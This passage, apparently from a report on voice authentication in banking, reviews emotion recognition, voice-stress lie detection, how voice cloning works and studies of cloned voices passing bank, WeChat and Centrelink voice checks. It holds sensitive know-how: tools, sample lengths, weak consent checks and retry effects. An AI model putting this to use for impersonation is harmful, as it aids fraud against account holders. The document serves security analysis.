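Fear is the emotion a bank would most want to detect in a coerced customer, but it has one of the lowest scores. It was easier to detect from the transcript than from the sound. Podcast speakers often say what frightened them, but a customer with a criminal listening in would avoid doing so. Fear was also the rarest emotion in the training data, with one clip for every 26 neutral ones, so more examples might improve detection.

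### When the listeners disagree

Newer models will probably score higher, but a clip often has no single correct label. In the challenge's training data, the raters reached no agreement on 15,932 clips, about 19 per cent of the total. The test set excluded such clips, which made the task easier than labelling every call a bank receives.

Omidi and Hansen (2026), in *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty*, measured disagreement in version 2.0 of MSP-Podcast, using nine categories: the eight emotions and "other". For each clip they calculated

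H = −(1 / log 9) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the raters' votes for category i. H is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the votes spread evenly over all nine. If five raters split three, one and one, H is 0.43. If they split two, one, one and one, it is 0.61.

The median was 0.45 in the larger test set and 0.48 in the smaller one. Between 26 and 34 per cent of the test clips were above 0.6. Omidi and Hansen gave some weight to the secondary emotions that raters noticed, so a high value can mean either that the raters disagreed or that the speaker expressed several emotions at once. Either way, one label describes the clip poorly.

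Software did much worse on these clips. In the larger test set, a conventionally trained model had a macro-F1 of 32.7 per cent on low-H clips and 14.5 per cent on high-H clips. The best of the ten training methods reached 18.1 per cent on the high-H clips. Some of the drop comes from the scoring, because a program may be marked wrong for choosing an emotion that two of the five raters heard. Chou (2024) argues in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* that researchers should keep minority ratings and test on ambiguous clips, and that systems should be allowed to report several emotions at once. Reporting several emotions would describe feelings more accurately, but it would give a bank a less definite signal.

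Raters also differ consistently in how they hear emotion. Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025), in *More Similar than Dissimilar*, trained a model to predict the individual ratings of 1,998 people. To use it on a new dataset, they matched each new rater to the most similar original rater, based on a small sample of ratings, which worked better than matching at random. A model trained on one group of listeners may therefore perform poorly on another partly because the new listeners hear emotion differently, even if the speakers behave the same way.

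Accuracy falls further when the language changes. Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, tested an English-trained model on Taiwanese Mandarin. On the development set, the correlation between its estimates and listeners' ratings was about 0.05 to 0.1 lower than for a model trained on Mandarin. Arousal transferred best. After adaptation with ten hours of Mandarin, the English model reached a correlation of 0.62 for arousal on the test set, slightly above the 0.61 of a model trained on 100 hours of Mandarin alone. For valence, even the Mandarin model reached only 0.37. A bank with customers in many languages could therefore measure how agitated they sound more reliably than whether the feeling is good or bad, but fear, anger and delight can all sound agitated.

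### Using emotion to adjust a voice check

Since strong emotion makes a voice harder to match, some researchers have tried to estimate the emotion first and correct for it. *Employing Emotion Cues to Verify Speakers in Emotional Talking Environments* (Shahin, 2017) describes a two-stage system that estimates the emotion, then checks the speaker with a model for that emotion. It uses hidden Markov models, an older statistical method for modelling sound sequences. Forty people spoke eight sentences in six emotions. Four of the sentences were used for training and four for testing.

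Adding the emotion stage cut the equal error rate (EER) from 14.75 per cent to 7.75 per cent. When Shahin deliberately passed on the wrong emotion, the EER was 15.11 per cent, so the stage helped only when it identified the emotion correctly. A simpler emotion recogniser, which did not model pitch and stress over longer stretches of speech, gave an EER of 15.58 per cent, so it did not help either.

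The successful recogniser was right about 92 per cent of the time, but it was tested on acted emotions from the same 40 people whose recordings had trained it. Current systems do far worse on natural speech from people they were not trained on. The method also needs recordings of every customer in every emotion, which a bank could hardly collect. The published formula for the second stage compares the chosen emotion with the other five but has no term for other speakers, so it is unclear how the system would reject an impostor expressing the same emotion.

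A later version, described in *Speaker Verification in Emotional Talking Environments based on Three-Stage Framework* (Shahin, 2018), added a stage that guessed the speaker's gender and had an EER of 9.50 per cent. The paper presents this as an improvement on the two-stage system, yet it gives that system's EER as 7.75 per cent. It also reports 12.05 per cent for a system built from simpler models, with an emotion stage but no gender stage. Those models had given 15.58 per cent a year earlier, on what appears to be the same data. These inconsistencies make the size of any benefit uncertain.

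Both systems identify the person by voice. They use the emotion estimate only to select a reference, and gender adds at most one bit of identifying information because half the population shares it. A modern bank could get a similar benefit more simply by including emotional speech when it trains or tests its speaker-recognition network.

### Moods, phone habits and bodily responses

Researchers can also study this question with phones, which record behaviour for weeks. *Studying the Impact of Mood on Identifying Smartphone Users* (Zanna, King and colleagues, 2019) analysed about 60 days of data from 19 students. Each sample summarised an hour of app use, location, calls, movement, background sound and screen locking. The researchers trained a program to recognise the students from these samples, then removed the hours in which students seemed happy, upset or stressed. They expected recognition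 to improve if mood was a source of error.

Recognition got worse when the researchers removed samples. That suggests mood did not seriously disturb the identity check, but it does not show that mood helped to identify anyone, because the program also had less data to learn from. The mood labels were also based on sparse data, since students had reported their feelings in only about 10 per cent of the hours. The researchers extended those reports to neighbouring hours or whole days.

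Here the identity came from habits, such as which apps a student used and where they went. Mood may change those habits differently from person to person. Zanna and colleagues cite earlier studies in which phone data predicted mood better with a separate model for each user. A system could in principle learn that one customer makes more calls when stressed and another makes fewer, but it would need weeks of data and a reliable record of mood. With weeks of data, ordinary habits would probably be enough to identify the customer.

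Bodily responses to emotional stimuli, as in Tulceanu's brainwave study and *Chill-Pass*, come closer to the idea of emotion as a credential. People may well respond in individual ways that persist over time. If so, the response pattern identifies the person, and the emotion is a way to produce it. But brain or heart signals may also differ between people when they feel nothing in particular. To show that emotion adds something, an experiment has to compare emotional and neutral recordings from the same people and sensors, then repeat the test on another day. Tulceanu's study had three usable volunteers, which is too few to settle the matter. A bank also can't measure such responses over an ordinary phone call.

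### Lie detection and duress

Banks and public bodies might also use emotion to judge whether a caller whose identity they already accept is lying or being coerced. This assumes that lying or coercion causes stress, and that stress changes the voice. Either assumption can be wrong. Practised liars may feel little stress, and truthful people may feel a lot when they phone about a missing payment.

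From 2007 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions piloted "voice risk analysis" with local councils. Software analysed claimants' voices for changes as they answered questions about their benefit claims by telephone, while trained staff listened for suspicious answers. Claimants rated as high risk faced further checks. In 2010 the department concluded that it could not show that the method worked effectively and consistently, and decided not to adopt it.

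Pilots of this kind are hard to interpret even when they seem to succeed. If staff and software judge a call together, the staff may have caught a false claim without the software's help. People may also drop a false claim because they believe a lie detector is listening, which would happen even if the software produced random numbers. A proper test has to check independently whether claims were true, for callers rated low risk as well as those rated high.

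Kelly Damphousse and colleagues tested two voice stress programs in an Oklahoma jail, as Damphousse reported in 2008 in the *NIJ Journal*, a US Department of Justice publication. They asked more than 300 arrestees about recent drug use, analysed the answers with the programs and checked them against urine samples. On average, the programs flagged 15 per cent of those who lied and 8.5 per cent of those who told the truth. The arrestees had little to lose by lying, so they may have been less stressed than someone committing fraud.

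Suppose a benefits office used a program with those error rates on 1,000 claims, of which 50 were false. It would flag about 8 of the false claims and 81 of the true ones. About one flagged claim in 12 would be false, compared with one in 20 overall, and the program would miss 42 false claims. An office that relaxed its checks on low-risk callers would let most of those 42 through.

Detecting duress is a more sympathetic use of emotion recognition because it aims to protect the caller, but coerced calls are likely to be much rarer than false claims, so a larger share of alerts would probably be wrong. Few recordings of real coercion exist to train or test a detector. A customer who has just lost money can sound as frightened as one under threat, and fear also makes a voice harder to match. The bank could therefore mistake a genuine victim for both an impostor and a suspicious caller. At most,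 signs of distress could prompt an agent to slow down and ask whether the customer is safe, within legal limits on emotion recognition such as those in the EU.

### Can synthetic speech imitate emotion too?

Speech synthesis can now imitate emotion as well as a voice. IndexTTS2, a speech model that researchers at the Chinese video company Bilibili presented in 2025, controls the two separately. It can take the voice from one recording and the emotion from another, or follow a written description of the emotion. It can therefore make a copied voice sound afraid or angry without a recording of the person sounding that way.

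Emotion in a voice is therefore poor evidence that a live human is speaking. A bank could ask callers to repeat a phrase cheerfully or angrily, but a synthesiser can also produce the requested emotion, and many genuine customers would perform badly. Because the bank does not know what the customer really feels, synthetic emotion only has to sound plausible to a listener or pass a classifier, and classifiers' labels often differ from listeners' judgements.

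A stress detector is even easier for an attacker to get past, because a synthetic voice can sound calm. The software would not flag the clone, but it would flag a genuine customer who called in a panic.

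## How is a voice cloned from public recordings?

Developers first train a cloning program's neural network on a huge collection of other people's speech until it can produce fluent speech in many voices. A sample of the target's speech then only has to supply what makes that voice different from the rest, so a few seconds or minutes can be enough.

Speech in the target's voice can be produced in two ways. Text-to-speech generates it from typed words. Voice conversion takes someone else's speech, recorded or live, and changes the voice while keeping the words. *Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025) reserves the term "cloning" for text-to-speech, but a bank has to guard against both.

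### From typed words to a voice

A text-to-speech system has three main parts. The first, text analysis, expands numbers and abbreviations into words and works out how to pronounce them. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, tested a Turkish system on 96 sentences containing digits. The system kept every important detail, such as an amount or a date, in 86 sentences with this step and in none without it. Some other systems handle raw text better.

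The acoustic model then generates a description of the sound, including its rhythm, its intonation and the timbre that distinguishes one voice from another. In older systems the description is a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Finally, a vocoder turns the description into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play.

Many recent systems use audio tokens instead of a spectrogram. A codec compresses speech into a sequence of code numbers, and a network predicts the next number in much the same way that a language model predicts the next word. The codec's decoder then does the vocoder's job. Microsoft's VALL-E drew wide attention to this design in 2023. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, describe a newer codec that divides each second into 15 frames and describes each frame with ten codes, each chosen from 4,096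 possibilities. A second of speech therefore takes

15 × 10 × log₂ 4,096 = 1,800 bits

or 150 choices by the network. A standard digital phone line uses 64,000 bits for the same second.

The network also needs a representation of the target speaker. This can be a speaker embedding, the same kind of list of numbers that a bank stores as a voiceprint. It can also be the sample itself, which the codec turns into tokens so that the network can continue in the same voice. ZONOS3-Mini accepts either. A raw sample carries the speaker's identity, the rhythm of the speech and the conditions of the recording, which can be a disadvantage when the recording is poor.

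Clark and colleagues measured how closely the clones resembled the target, using cosine similarity multiplied by 100. On clean read speech, clones made from embeddings scored 83.4 and clones made from raw samples scored 76.5. On recordings made in uncontrolled conditions, the scores fell to 77.3 and 58.1. The embedding score probably fell less because embedding networks learn to ignore noise and echo. This also means that a clone does not require a studio recording.

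### Converting one voice into another

Voice conversion starts from speech rather than text. *Conan* (Zhang, Tian and Duan, 2025) uses a typical arrangement of three components. The first extracts what was said in the source speech, keeping as little as possible of what identifies the speaker. The second extracts the target's vocal characteristics from a reference recording. The third, a vocoder, combines the two and produces the sound.

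Voice conversion usually keeps the speaker's timing, so an impostor's pauses and emphasis may remain in the converted audio. A verifier might detect the impostor from these habits, unless it relies mostly on timbre.

Conversion is well suited to a live call because the impostor can simply talk. The program has to keep up, and it cannot wait for the end of a sentence before it starts. *MeanVC* (2025) describes a converter that runs on a single processor core. It collects 160 milliseconds of speech at a time and needs 0.322 seconds of computing for each second of sound, so the delay is

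160 + 0.322 × 160 ≈ 212 milliseconds

before the phone network adds its own. *Zero-VC* (2026) describes a converter that does not wait for any upcoming sound, and that needs only 0.063 seconds of computing per second of speech on a server processor. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *X-VC*, still consider it hard to combine a close likeness with a short delay.

Criminals do not need the best research system to clone a voice. The security company NCC Group concluded in 2025 that real-time cloning tools were "accessible to those with even limited technical and financial means". The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published letters to cloning companies in which Senator Margaret Wood Hassan quoted that finding.

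Text-to-speech is now also fast enough for conversation. Saygili and colleagues' system produces its first sound within 32 milliseconds, so composing the words causes more delay than converting them to speech.

### From hours of speech to seconds

Earlier cloning systems needed hours of the target's speech. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that many now need only minutes. VALL-E's developers had already claimed in 2023 that three seconds were enough.

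These figures describe different methods. An adapted model has some of its weights changed to fit one speaker. A zero-shot model keeps the same weights for everyone and takes the sample as an input each time it generates speech. ElevenLabs, a large commercial supplier, offers both. According to the company's *Voice cloning*, its instant clones use the sample only as a reference while generating speech, while its professional clones modify the model. The table shows how much speech some current systems need. The figures for the three open systems come from Hong and colleagues.

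| System | Method | Speech from the target |
|---|---|---|
| RVC (open) | Voice conversion, adapted | 10–30 minutes |
| Bert-VITS2 (open) | Text-to-speech, adapted | 1–5 minutes |
| GPT-SoVITS (open) | Text-to-speech, adapted | 0.5–2 minutes |
| ElevenLabs, professional | Text-to-speech, adapted | 30–180 minutes |
| ElevenLabs, instant | Text-to-speech, zero-shot | At least 10 seconds, preferably 1–2 minutes |
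| Alania-2 | Text-to-speech, zero-shot | Preferably 20–30 seconds |

The minimum sample length indicates little about a clone's quality. Saygili and colleagues found that samples of 20 to 30 seconds worked best for their zero-shot clones. ElevenLabs says that using more than two or three minutes of audio improves an instant clone only slightly. It also warns that instant cloning may work poorly for an unusual voice or an accent that was rare in the training data. The voices of customers with such accents may therefore be harder to clone from a short sample, but speaker verification also tends to be less accurate for these customers.

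Adaptation usually gives a closer likeness, and it can now be fast. Saygili and colleagues used a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. In a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, full retraining changes about a million weights. An adapter of rank 8, for example, adds two thin matrices with a total of 2 × 1,024 × 8 = 16,384 weights. Training the adapter in the study took about two minutes and raised similarity well above that of the instant clones.

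Open systems now perform nearly as well as commercial ones. ZONOS3-Mini, which anyone can download, runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Its developers trained it on 6.1 million hours of speech and tested it in 35 languages. In a comparison with closed commercial systems in four of those languages, it had the second-highest speaker similarity on clean recordings and the highest on uncontrolled ones. A speech recogniser had an average word error rate of 6.7 per cent on ZONOS3-Mini's output and 9.5 per cent on the real recordings.

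### Why a good clone tends to pass

The developers of cloning systems and the developers of verifiers measure likeness in the same way. Clark and colleagues scored their clones with ReDimNet, one of the speaker verification networks that Baali and colleagues had tested. They also used it in training. The model produced eight versions of each sentence, and the training process made versions with a high reward more likely:

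reward = 0.9 × max(0, 1 − WER/2) + 0.1 × similarity/100

WER is the word error rate when a speech recogniser transcribes the clone. If two versions of a sentence have every word right but similarities of 85 and 75, their rewards are 0.985 and 0.975. This small difference can decide which version is preferred, because the process compares only versions of the same sentence. This stage and an earlier one that discouraged failed recordings together raised average similarity only from 79.8 to 81.2, so most of the likeness was already there.

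On clean speech, the finished clones scored 83.4 for similarity to the target speaker, while the speaker's own other recordings scored 70.7. This is possible because a person's voice varies between recordings, while a clone can stay close to the one it copies. On uncontrolled recordings, the real speakers scored slightly higher than the clones, at 79.3 against 77.3. Both comparisons appear to measure similarity to the sample that the system copied. A bank's voiceprint comes from a different recording, often made over the telephone, so a clone made from a podcast would probably match it less well.

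The bank's network will also differ from the one the developers used, but a clone that scores well for likeness on one network seems to score well on others. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports similarity scores from three verification networks, and the same cloning system came first on all three. It reproduced even the acoustic quirks of the sample, though it got more words wrong. Some competing systems produced a clean, studio-like voice that was easier to understand but scored lower for likeness, so the clone that sounds best to a person is not always the one a verifier scores highest.

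Zhao and colleagues tested whether clones of different people remain distinguishable by replacing every recording in a standard verification test with a zero-shot clone of it. With full-length samples and the best of three cloning systems, the equal error rate was 3.17 per cent, compared with 2.05 per cent for real speech. With two-second samples, the best result was 8.72 per cent, compared with 5.39 per cent for real speech. The results show that a clone keeps much of what a verifier uses to tell people apart, but that clones made from very short samples lose more of it. Because the test compared clones only with other clones, it does not show how many would get past a bank's voice check.

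An impostor needs a clone that closely matches the target's genuine voiceprint. Hong and colleagues measured this match for three cloning systems and found average similarities between 0.56 and 0.68. They report that two genuine recordings of one person typically score 0.6 to 0.8. The ranges overlap enough for many clones to pass the threshold. But the researchers gave each system 20 minutes of clean speech per person, so their results do not apply directly to a clone made from a voicemail greeting.

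Clones also pass because developers train verifiers only to tell speakers apart. The training recordings are normally all of humans, so the network does not learn to tell human speech from synthetic speech. Given a clone, it computes an embedding close to that of the person the clone resembles. Training the network to tolerate background noise and phone distortion may also make it tolerate traces left by synthesis.

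Even before voice cloning, a replayed recording could get past early verification systems. Researchers showed this in the 1990s, according to Kamel and colleagues. A bank needs a spoofing detector for the separate task of judging whether speech is live and human.

### Why a voice makes a poor secret

Hong and colleagues note that 10 to 30 minutes of a target's speech is readily available from social media, podcasts or public speeches. That is true of executives and podcasters, but many bank customers have published much less. Zero-shot systems need less speech, so a voicemail greeting or a short family video may be enough for a rough clone. Customers can't know how much of their speech is public, because other people may have posted recordings of them.

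A fixed phrase offers little protection, because a clone can say any sentence, including ones the customer has never spoken.

A customer cannot replace their voice after somebody clones it. A bank can delete a voiceprint and enrol the customer again, but the old clone will still resemble the new voiceprint because both come from the same voice. The clone may also work at every other organisation that recognises the customer by voice, whereas a careful customer uses a different password for each. A recording that is a few years old can still be useful for cloning, because ageing over that time makes little difference to a voice match. Researchers are experimenting with adding noise to recordings to make them harder to clone, but this cannot protect recordings already in circulation.

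### Consent checks at cloning services

Commercial services can try to confirm that a speaker has agreed to the cloning. The weakest check is a box that the user ticks. In a stronger check, the user reads a sentence aloud and the service compares that voice with the uploaded sample.

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit, tested six voice-cloning services in early 2025 and concluded in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required users only to tick a box, according to NBC Miami. Resemble AI asked for a live recording but accepted one that the testers played from a computer. Only Descript had a somewhat effective check, which required a spoken statement of consent, but users could fake the statement with a clone from another service.

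ElevenLabs has since described stronger measures. Its Voice CAPTCHA compares the uploaded voice with a live recording of the user reading a newly generated script, according to ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026). This is a form of speaker verification, so a clone or a good mimic could in principle defeat it, and the company acknowledges that the check cannot guarantee that a recording belongs to the user. ElevenLabs also blocks the voices of politicians and celebrities, but this does not protect ordinary bank customers. The company says it can trace generated speech to an account, which may help investigators after a fraud if the account leads to a real person.

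Other services may have changed less. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes tests of Speechify, which accepts samples of five to 60 seconds. The service asked users to read a script but did not check whether they did, and users could skip this step by uploading a file. They still had to tick a box saying they had the right to use the voice. The complaint is an advocacy document seeking regulatory action against the company, but its account of the tick box agrees with the earlier test.

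Checks for the speaker's consent can make casual misuse harder, but a company can only enforce them on its own service, not on an open model that somebody runs on a laptop.

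## How often do cloned voices pass voice authentication in tests?

In one study of more than 7,000 speakers, voice authentication systems accepted between 4 and 97 per cent of clones, depending on which program made the clone and which system checked it. The share of clones a system accepted is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often it accepted ordinary impostors.

### A verifier that admits one stranger in 10,000

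In a January 2026 paper, Hong and colleagues, two of whom work at the Chinese online bank WeBank, tested cloned voices against a strict verifier. They gave three open cloning systems 20 minutes of speech from each of 25 men and 25 women in a public collection of Mandarin recordings. Each system then produced 20 minutes of new speech per person. The verifier used ECAPA-TDNN, the embedding network that Zhao and colleagues had tested on short clips, with a threshold chosen to accept 0.01 per cent of ordinary impostors.

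| Cloning system | Method | Bypass rate | Average similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | Text-to-speech | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Text-to-speech | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | Voice conversion | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Even RVC's clones passed at about 4,300 times the intended rate for strangers.

The team did not publish the threshold, but the table's figures imply a range for it. If each program's scores spread evenly around their average, a bypass rate above 50 per cent puts the average above the threshold, and a rate below 50 per cent puts it below. The threshold then lies between RVC's 0.558 and GPT-SoVITS's 0.598. A bank would need a threshold of about 0.68 to stop just half of the Bert-VITS2 clones. Genuine pairs of recordings typically score 0.6 to 0.8, so that threshold would turn away many of its own customers. Hong and colleagues do not report how many genuine speakers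 the verifier rejected at the original threshold.

Their experiment does not fully support the claim in their abstract that models trained on "very small samples" can easily bypass "commercial speaker verification systems". Twenty minutes of speech is not a very small sample, and the paper names no commercial product among the verifiers. ECAPA-TDNN is a standard research design, which the team trained on celebrity videos from VoxCeleb. A bank in China would probably train its system on Mandarin telephone calls instead.

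The false match rate of 0.01 per cent is also uncertain. The researchers tuned the threshold on a development set. If this was their own development group of ten speakers, it contained only 45 different pairs of people, far too few to establish a rate of one in 10,000. A somewhat higher false match rate would not change the main result, because clones passed far more often than strangers.

### Clones from a single short clip

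In 2025, Wang, Chen and colleagues at Zhejiang University presented *From One Stolen Utterance*, a larger study that predates the one Hong and colleagues describe as the first systematic evaluation of its kind. The team used three text-to-speech systems and two voice converters to clone 7,182 speakers from public collections of mostly English speech. They gave each program a single clip of less than 15 seconds per speaker and did not adjust the output. The table shows bypass rates for two research verifiers and for a commercial service from iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech technology company whose customers include over 200 financial institutions. To limit costs, the team tested ElevenLabs and iFLYTEK on only about 500 speakers.

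| Cloning program | Method | ECAPA-TDNN | ResNet | iFLYTEK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS | Text-to-speech | 91.4% | 96.6% | 77.2% |
| ElevenLabs | Text-to-speech | 86.5% | 87.2% | 81.1% |
| VALL-E X | Text-to-speech | 80.9% | 79.9% | 67.9% |
| DDDM-VC | Voice conversion | 32.8% | 38.5% | 42.0% |
| FreeVC | Voice conversion | 11.2% | 11.8% | 27.2% |

ECAPA-TDNN accepted up to 91 per cent of clones made from 15 seconds of speech in Wang and colleagues' test, compared with at most 83 per cent of those made from 20 minutes of speech in Hong and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues do not report how often their research verifiers accepted ordinary impostors, so a looser threshold may explain the difference.

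In the Zhejiang study, longer samples helped, though not by much after the first 15 seconds. Clones made from five seconds of speech passed 65 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for 15 seconds and 85 per cent for 30 seconds. Noise in the sample mattered more. The pass rate was 80 per cent at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, 58 per cent at 20 decibels and 22 per cent at 10 decibels, where the speech still has ten times the power of the noise. The voice of a customer whose only public recordings come from noisy parties is therefore harder to clone than that of someone who gives interviews, although Wang and colleagues warn that software can clean up some poor recordings.

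The voice converters did much worse than the text-to-speech programs, and FreeVC's results suggest this is because they generalise poorly to new voices. FreeVC was trained on VCTK, a collection of 110 English speakers. ECAPA-TDNN accepted 72 per cent of FreeVC's clones of people in that collection, but only about 10 per cent of its clones of people in the two largest other collections. Converters may have improved since, and RVC's 43.1 per cent shows that conversion can work much better when the program adapts to the target.

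An uncommon accent did not reliably protect speakers. ECAPA-TDNN accepted 59 per cent of XTTS's clones of Nigerian English speakers and 92 per cent of its clones of British and Irish speakers. With iFLYTEK, the rates were 95 per cent for Nigerian speakers and 70 per cent for British and Irish speakers. The study included only 31 Nigerian speakers, so both gaps are imprecise. The target's sex made no significant difference overall. Clones of people in their seventies passed 5.6 percentage points less often than clones of teenagers.

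Wang and colleagues also played clones to 30 people, who knew that some of the voices were synthetic. The listeners judged 68 per cent of the ElevenLabs clones to be human speech, against 69 per cent of the real recordings. How well clones fooled listeners did not predict how often software accepted them. Listeners thought that FreeVC's clones came from the target speaker 57 per cent of the time, five times the rate at which ECAPA-TDNN accepted them. A clone that a bank's software would reject may still deceive a customer's relatives.

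### A bank's app and other working services

The same team tested the mobile app of an unnamed nationwide bank and the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Eighteen Chinese student volunteers supplied the voices. The bank asks customers to read out a new random eight-digit number each time, while WeChat reuses the number from enrolment. The researchers played the clones aloud to the apps. The bank's app accepted 45 per cent of the clips made with XTTS and 31 per cent of those made with VALL-E X. WeChat accepted 30 and 24 per cent, respectively.

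The bank rejected more of these two programs' clones than iFLYTEK's service or the research verifiers did, possibly because its threshold was stricter, it had a spoofing detector, or the loudspeaker degraded the clones. The researchers completed a transfer in the app and a withdrawal at a cash machine. They did not try to overcome the bank's other authentication factors, so the rates apply only to the voice check.

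Some features of the experiment probably made the clones more likely to pass. Each volunteer made clean recordings in a single ten-minute session, so the sample used for cloning closely matched the speech used for enrolment. The team also built the enrolment samples by joining recorded digits together instead of using live speech, which may have made the voiceprints more like the clones. In a real attack, the criminal would usually have an older recording from a different microphone, and the customer would have enrolled in person.

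The bank acknowledged the vulnerability and asked the researchers to delay publication by six months. Amazon and Alibaba also acknowledged weaknesses in their smart speakers. An Amazon Echo answered requests for private information from all 18 XTTS clones and completed purchases for 15. Alibaba's TmallGenie completed purchases for all 18. These devices mainly use voice to tell members of a household apart, so their results are a poor guide to how a bank's system would perform.

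Other tests of commercial services also show that clones can pass, but provide less evidence of how often. *ClearMask* (2025), a study of ways to protect recordings from cloning, used commercial platforms to clone voices from as little as ten seconds of clear speech. Almost all the clones of unprotected voices passed ECAPA-TDNN, and over 80 per cent passed a speaker recognition service from the company Soniox. When the researchers altered the recordings before cloning, fewer than 2 per cent of the clones passed ECAPA-TDNN and none passed Soniox.

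An attacker may not need a recording of the target's voice. In *Can I Hear Your Face?*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) generated voices from a single photograph of the target's face. They found all eight systems they tested vulnerable, including WeChat's and Microsoft Azure's. The attack may seldom work, but it means that customers with no speech online are still not completely safe.

### What happens over three tries

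If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, RVC's bypass rate of 43.1 per cent in the Hong test would give a chance over three attempts of

1 − (1 − 0.431)³ = 1 − 0.569³ ≈ 0.82

or 82 per cent. On the same assumption, the chance would be 92 per cent for GPT-SoVITS and over 99 per cent for Bert-VITS2.

Real attempts are not independent, because every clip imitates the same person and the system compares each one with the same voiceprint. If a program copies a customer's voice badly, its second clip will probably fail for the same reason as its first. In the most extreme case, clones of 43.1 per cent of customers would always pass and clones of the rest would always fail, so the chance of passing at least once in three attempts would still be 43.1 per cent. The real figure should lie between 43 and 82 per cent if the attacker does not improve the clone between attempts.

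Wang and colleagues measured the effect by counting the targets for whom at least one clip passed. The table compares their counts with those expected if attempts were independent.

| System and cloning program | Clips accepted | Attempts | Targets reached if independent | Targets reached in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank app, XTTS | 45% | 3 | 84% | 69% |
| Bank app, VALL-E X | 31% | 3 | 68% | 67% |
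| WeChat, XTTS | 30% | 10 | 97% | 57% |
| WeChat, VALL-E X | 24% | 10 | 94% | 81% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, FreeVC | 11% | 10 | 70% | 36% |

On WeChat, XTTS clips passed more often than VALL-E X clips, but VALL-E X eventually got into more accounts because its successes were spread across more volunteers. XTTS succeeded mostly with volunteers whose voices it copied well. A bank that looked only at the success rate per clip would misjudge which program put more of its customers at risk.

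The figures for the bank and WeChat come from only 18 people, so the bank's 69 per cent is compatible with a true share of about 45 to 85 per cent. The FreeVC result is based on more than 7,000 speakers, and its measured share was also far below the share expected under independence. An earlier study, *Hello, It's Me* (2021), also suggests that voices differ. It tested six cloned logins to WeChat for each participant, and all six worked for one of them.

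Retries also explain a widely quoted success rate of up to 99 per cent from 2023. According to the University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner reached that rate after six attempts on some of the weaker voice authentication systems. Against Amazon Connect, a service for call centres, they succeeded 10 per cent of the time with one four-second attack and over 40 per cent of the time within 30 seconds. At 10 per cent per attempt, six independent attempts would succeed at least once 47 per cent of the time. The researchers designed their attack to evade the systems' spoofing detectors, so the results do not apply to ordinary clones.

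### A reporter's clone at Lloyds

Journalists have tested working phone services by cloning their own voices. These tests show what a caller can reach after passing the voice check. They can't be used to estimate how often cloned voices pass, because each test involved one person and editors are more likely to publish a successful break-in than a failed one.

In 2023 Joseph Cox called Lloyds Bank in Britain using an AI clone of his own voice, as he describes in Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*. He made the clone with a free ElevenLabs service from about five minutes of his speech. The bank's automated system asked for his date of birth, then for the sentence "my voice is my password". It rejected the clone several times before accepting a revised version, which let Cox hear his balances and a list of recent transactions and transfers.

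His failures show the other limit of the retry calculation. He changed the clone after the early rejections, so his later attempts were more likely to pass than his first. A system that immediately tells callers whether they passed lets an attacker adjust a clone in this way, unless it locks the account or refers the caller to an agent after a few failures.

Besides the voice, Cox had to supply only a date of birth. The login formally combined two kinds of proof, but its security depended mostly on the voice check because, as Vice points out, criminals can often find a date of birth through data breaches or social media.

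Lloyds replied that it was aware of synthetic voices and was deploying countermeasures, but had not seen one used to defraud its customers. It said that Voice ID was optional, was more secure than traditional checks based on what customers know, and had considerably reduced telephone banking fraud. These claims can be true even though the clone passed, because a voice check can stop many criminals who have bought a customer's security answers but have no voice clone, and still be weak against the few who have one.

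A clone of Wall Street Journal columnist Joanna Stern's voice also passed her bank's voice check in the United States in 2023 and fooled her family, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Clone Successfully Bypasses Bank Security and Deceives Family* (2023).

### Centrelink

In 2023, Guardian Australia's Nick Evershed used a clone of his own voice to pass voice authentication at Centrelink, the Australian government's welfare service. He made the clone from four minutes of audio with a free program, according to Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud*. He also needed his customer reference number, which Centrelink prints on its letters, so a thief could get it from discarded post.

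Centrelink customers enrol by repeating "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times (Services Australia, *Create your voiceprint*). Customers with a voiceprint do not need a PIN or answers to security questions when they call (Australian Government Architecture website). A cloned voice therefore replaced nearly all the proof of identity that a caller would otherwise have had to give.

YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition* reports that a caller with access to a customer's account could see payment records and bank details and order replacement healthcare and concession cards. About 3.8 million Centrelink customers had used a voiceprint by the end of February 2023, and the Australian Taxation Office had enrolled more than 7.1 million people. In the 2021–22 financial year, callers used voice verification 56,000 times each working day.

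Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, continued to tell customers on its website that the system "can tell when someone is pretending to be you". Its spokesman Hank Jongen called voice recognition a "highly secure authentication method". He said the agency continually looked for threats and applied further tests when it noticed unusual circumstances. Those tests evidently did not stop Evershed, but he was calling about his own account, so the agency may have seen nothing else suspicious about the call.

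Nuance, which supplied the technology, referred the Guardian to a blog post claiming 86 to 99 per cent accuracy in detecting synthetic voices, according to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*. If accuracy here means the share of synthetic voices detected, the software would miss 1 to 14 of every 100 clones. Evershed did not say how many attempts he made, so his result could be consistent with Nuance's claim.

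### Santander and Halifax

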